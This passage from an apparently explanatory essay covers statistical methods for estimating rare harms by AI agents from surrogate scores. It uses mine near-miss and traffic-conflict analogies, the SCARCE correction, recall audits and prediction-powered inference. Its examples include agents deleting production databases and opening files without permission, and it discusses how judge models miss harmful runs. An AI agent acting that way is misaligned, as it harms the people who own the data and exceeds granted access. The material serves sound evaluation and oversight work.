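*Heinrich Revisited*, a follow-up by Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020), supports using the triangle within individual mines, with caveats, and recommends that companies keep investigating near misses. But its data also show that near misses and deaths can have very different causes. Roof falls made up 73% of the near misses and 9% of the deaths. Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyor belts, made up 0.4% of the near misses and 29% of the deaths. Reporting rules probably explain part of the difference, because mines had to report an unplanned roof fall even if it hurt nobody, while the rules had no similar entry for haulage. A score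 calibrated on these near misses would give most of its weight to roof falls and almost none to haulage.

### Traffic conflicts and crashes

Road engineers count traffic conflicts, situations in which two road users risk a collision unless one changes course or speed. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) notes general agreement that more conflicts can indicate a less safe road, but continuing debate about how conflicts relate to crashes.

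The Federal Highway Administration simulated traffic at 83 urban intersections and compared the conflicts with crashes in insurance records. There were about 20,000 conflicts per crash. The agency's 2009 summary, *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, reports that conflicts explained 41% of the variation in crashes between intersections, while models that used only average daily traffic explained 68%. The comparison somewhat favored the traffic models, because the simulations covered only the morning peak and the traffic figures covered the whole day. The result still suggests checking an agent's score against a simpler measure. If the number of production connections predicts lost databases as well as an elaborate milestone score does, the evaluator doesn't need the score.

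Other studies are more encouraging. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, extrapolated from near misses to estimate right-angle collisions at 12 intersections. Seven of the 12 estimates fell within the range implied by crash records, although they watched each site for only eight hours. They calculated that three to six weeks of observation would give about the same precision as four years of crash counts.

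The quality of the simulation matters too. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, simulated five intersections in Leeds with two models of driver behaviour. Near misses from a model trained on real traffic gave crash predictions in line with police records. Near misses from a standard rule-based model gave no meaningful predictions, presumably because nobody had adjusted it to those intersections. Directly counting the crashes simulated with the trained model also gave poor predictions. Liu and colleagues had expected this, because even very large driving datasets contain hardly any crashes to learn from. A simulated company could have the same weakness if it reproduces ordinary logins and warnings well but not the backup failure that turns a mistake into a catastrophe.

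A relationship can also be much stronger in one place than in another. In the hard-braking study, Li and colleagues compared data from cars using Google's Android Auto with police-reported crashes. Roads with more hard braking had more crashes in both Virginia and California, but the coefficient was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. A planner could use hard braking to look for dangerous roads in either state, but applying Virginia's coefficient to California would give misleading crash predictions.

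### Correcting the flagged rate

*SCARCE*, published in June 2026, learns a score and then corrects the result with labelled examples. Its main test estimates how often attackers get harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B:

1. A judge model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, reads each answer. The method takes the judge's internal representation of the answer, a list of 4,096 numbers, and compresses it to 64.
2. The score is the answer's position along one direction in that space. The direction in which the representations varied most worked best.
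3. The researchers set a threshold that about a quarter of the known harmful answers exceed.
4. Subset simulation estimates how often an answer's score crosses the threshold.
5. A correction converts this flagged rate into an estimate of the true rate of harmful answers.

The correction is necessary because the score itself defines the event in step 4. Some flagged answers are harmless, and some harmful answers go unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful cases that the score flags. The flagged rate times precision gives the share of all cases that are both flagged and harmful. So does the true rate times recall. Therefore

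$$\text{true rate}=\text{flagged rate}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Suppose a score flags 200 of 10,000 agent runs (2%) and its precision is 5%, so ten of the flagged runs are harmful. The true rate of harm then depends on recall. If recall is 50%, those ten are half of all the harmful runs, so there are 20 in total and the true rate is 0.2%. If recall is 10%, the same ten are a tenth of the harmful runs, so there are 100 in total and the true rate is 1%.

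With its best score, *SCARCE* produced estimates that differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average. But the reference rates were themselves uncertain by about 28% in either direction, so this agreement can't show that the method was accurate to within 2.6%. Harmful answers were also not rare in the data. Attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and the researchers scaled these rates down by an assumed share of attackers among all users, such as one in a thousand. The judge both supplied the representations behind the score and determined which answers counted as harmful. A score for lost databases would have to predict an outcome that doesn't depend on the judge.

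The researchers then tried a different style of attack. When they kept the precision and recall from the original attacks, the estimate was about 42% too low. When they measured both again on the new attacks, the error fell to 2.93%. The same score could therefore be used on the new attacks, but its correction had to be recalculated. The intervals around the new estimates leave out the uncertainty in the remeasured precision and recall.

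A score's precision depends on how rare the harm is, even if its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. Suppose a score flags half of the harmful migrations and 1% of the harmless ones. In a calibration set where half the runs are harmful, its precision is 98%. Among ordinary migrations, where 5 in 10,000 are harmful, its precision is about 2.4%. An evaluator who used 98% in the correction would estimate the risk at about 2%, which is 40 times the true rate of 0.05%.

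### Why recall is the hardest term to measure

In the example with 10,000 runs, auditors can measure precision by reading only the 200 flagged runs. To measure recall, they also have to find out how many of the other 9,800 runs are harmful. If recall is 50%, ten of them are, or one in 980.

If the auditors read 300 randomly chosen unflagged runs and find no harm, then by the rule of three, up to about 1% of the unflagged runs, or 98 runs, could still be harmful. Recall could therefore be anywhere from about 9% to 100%. Showing that it is at least 50% would take about 3,000 audits that find no harm. By then the auditors would have read almost a third of all the runs, which is the work the score was meant to reduce.

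A relatively easy test is to stage some harmful runs and count how many the score flags. An engineer could make the agent delete the database in 100 different ways and find that the score flags 90 of them. That measures recall for the deletions the engineer thought of. If most real losses come from a clean-up script that the engineer didn't consider, the true recall could be far below 90%.

### Adding an audited correction

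Another way to correct a cheap score is to compare it with the truth on a random sample and add the average difference. Statisticians call this a difference estimator, and recent work on AI develops it under the name prediction-powered inference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a general formula, which in its simplest form is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{U}\sum_{\text{unaudited}} g_j+\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{audited}}(Y_i-g_i)$$

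Here $g$ is the score, $Y$ is the harm indicator, $U$ is the number of unaudited runs and $L$ is the number of audited runs. If the score is too high by 0.05 on average, the second term is −0.05 on average and cancels the error. The estimate is unbiased however bad the score is, as long as the auditors choose their runs at random.

For example, a judge model might read 10,000 runs and flag 30% of them for a common kind of misconduct, such as using files that the agent had no permission to open. People then audit another 400 runs and find that the judge wrongly flagged 30 and missed 10. The correction is $(10-30)/400$, or −5 percentage points, so the estimated rate is 25%. Its standard error is about 1.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the 400 audits alone. Without the judge, people would have to audit about 700 runs for the same precision.

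Leaving out the correction is risky. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) tested the method on several scientific datasets and also computed confidence intervals that treated the predictions as true. Those uncorrected intervals missed the true value in every application.

The method helps much less with rare harms. In the earlier example, the judge catches every lost database but also flags 1% of the harmless migrations. An audit of 400 runs has an 82% chance of containing no losses. The judge's false alarms vary so much from sample to sample that the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 50 in 10,000, ten times the true rate. An estimate from the audits alone has a standard error of about 11 in 10,000.

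The general formula multiplies the judge's score by a weight. With a suitable weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from the audits alone, but in this example even the best weight reduces the variance by only about 5%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calculates how many labels a study needs and finds that uninformative predictions don't reduce the number at all, and the judge's scores here are only slightly better than uninformative.

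Auditors can do better by reading every flagged run and a random sample of the rest. In 10,000 migrations, they would read about 105 flagged runs, including five real losses. But if they also read 295 of the others, a single loss in that sample would represent about 34 losses among all the unflagged runs and raise the estimate from 5 to 39 losses per 10,000 runs.

The difference estimator also saves little when the harm is a lost database. It reduces the number of labels that people have to produce, but a program can already label a migration at almost no cost. Most of the cost comes from running the agent often enough for any losses to occur.

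### What a report should disclose

A report that relies on a graded score should tell readers:

- how the evaluator defined the harm and checked for it, and how many harms occurred in how many runs, with an upper limit if there were none
- the scoring rule, including its milestones, weights, units, threshold and any judge model, and whether the evaluator fixed the rule before seeing the results
- the version of the agent, its instructions and tools, the tasks, and any limits on time or tokens
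- how often continuations from each score ended in harm, how many continuations there were, and how well a simple alternative predicted the same outcomes
- how many low-scoring runs people audited, how they chose them, and what they found
- whether anyone trained the agent against the score or used the score to choose which version to release.

If the report converts the score into a probability, it should also show how much that probability depends on recall. Suppose auditors confirmed ten harmful runs among the 200 flagged ones and found none in 300 of the other 9,800. The ten confirmed cases make up 0.1% of the 10,000 runs. Including harmful runs the audit could have missed, the rate could be as high as about 1.1%, before allowing for chance variation in the ten cases. The report should give that whole range, because a single figure such as 0.2% would rest on a guess about recall.
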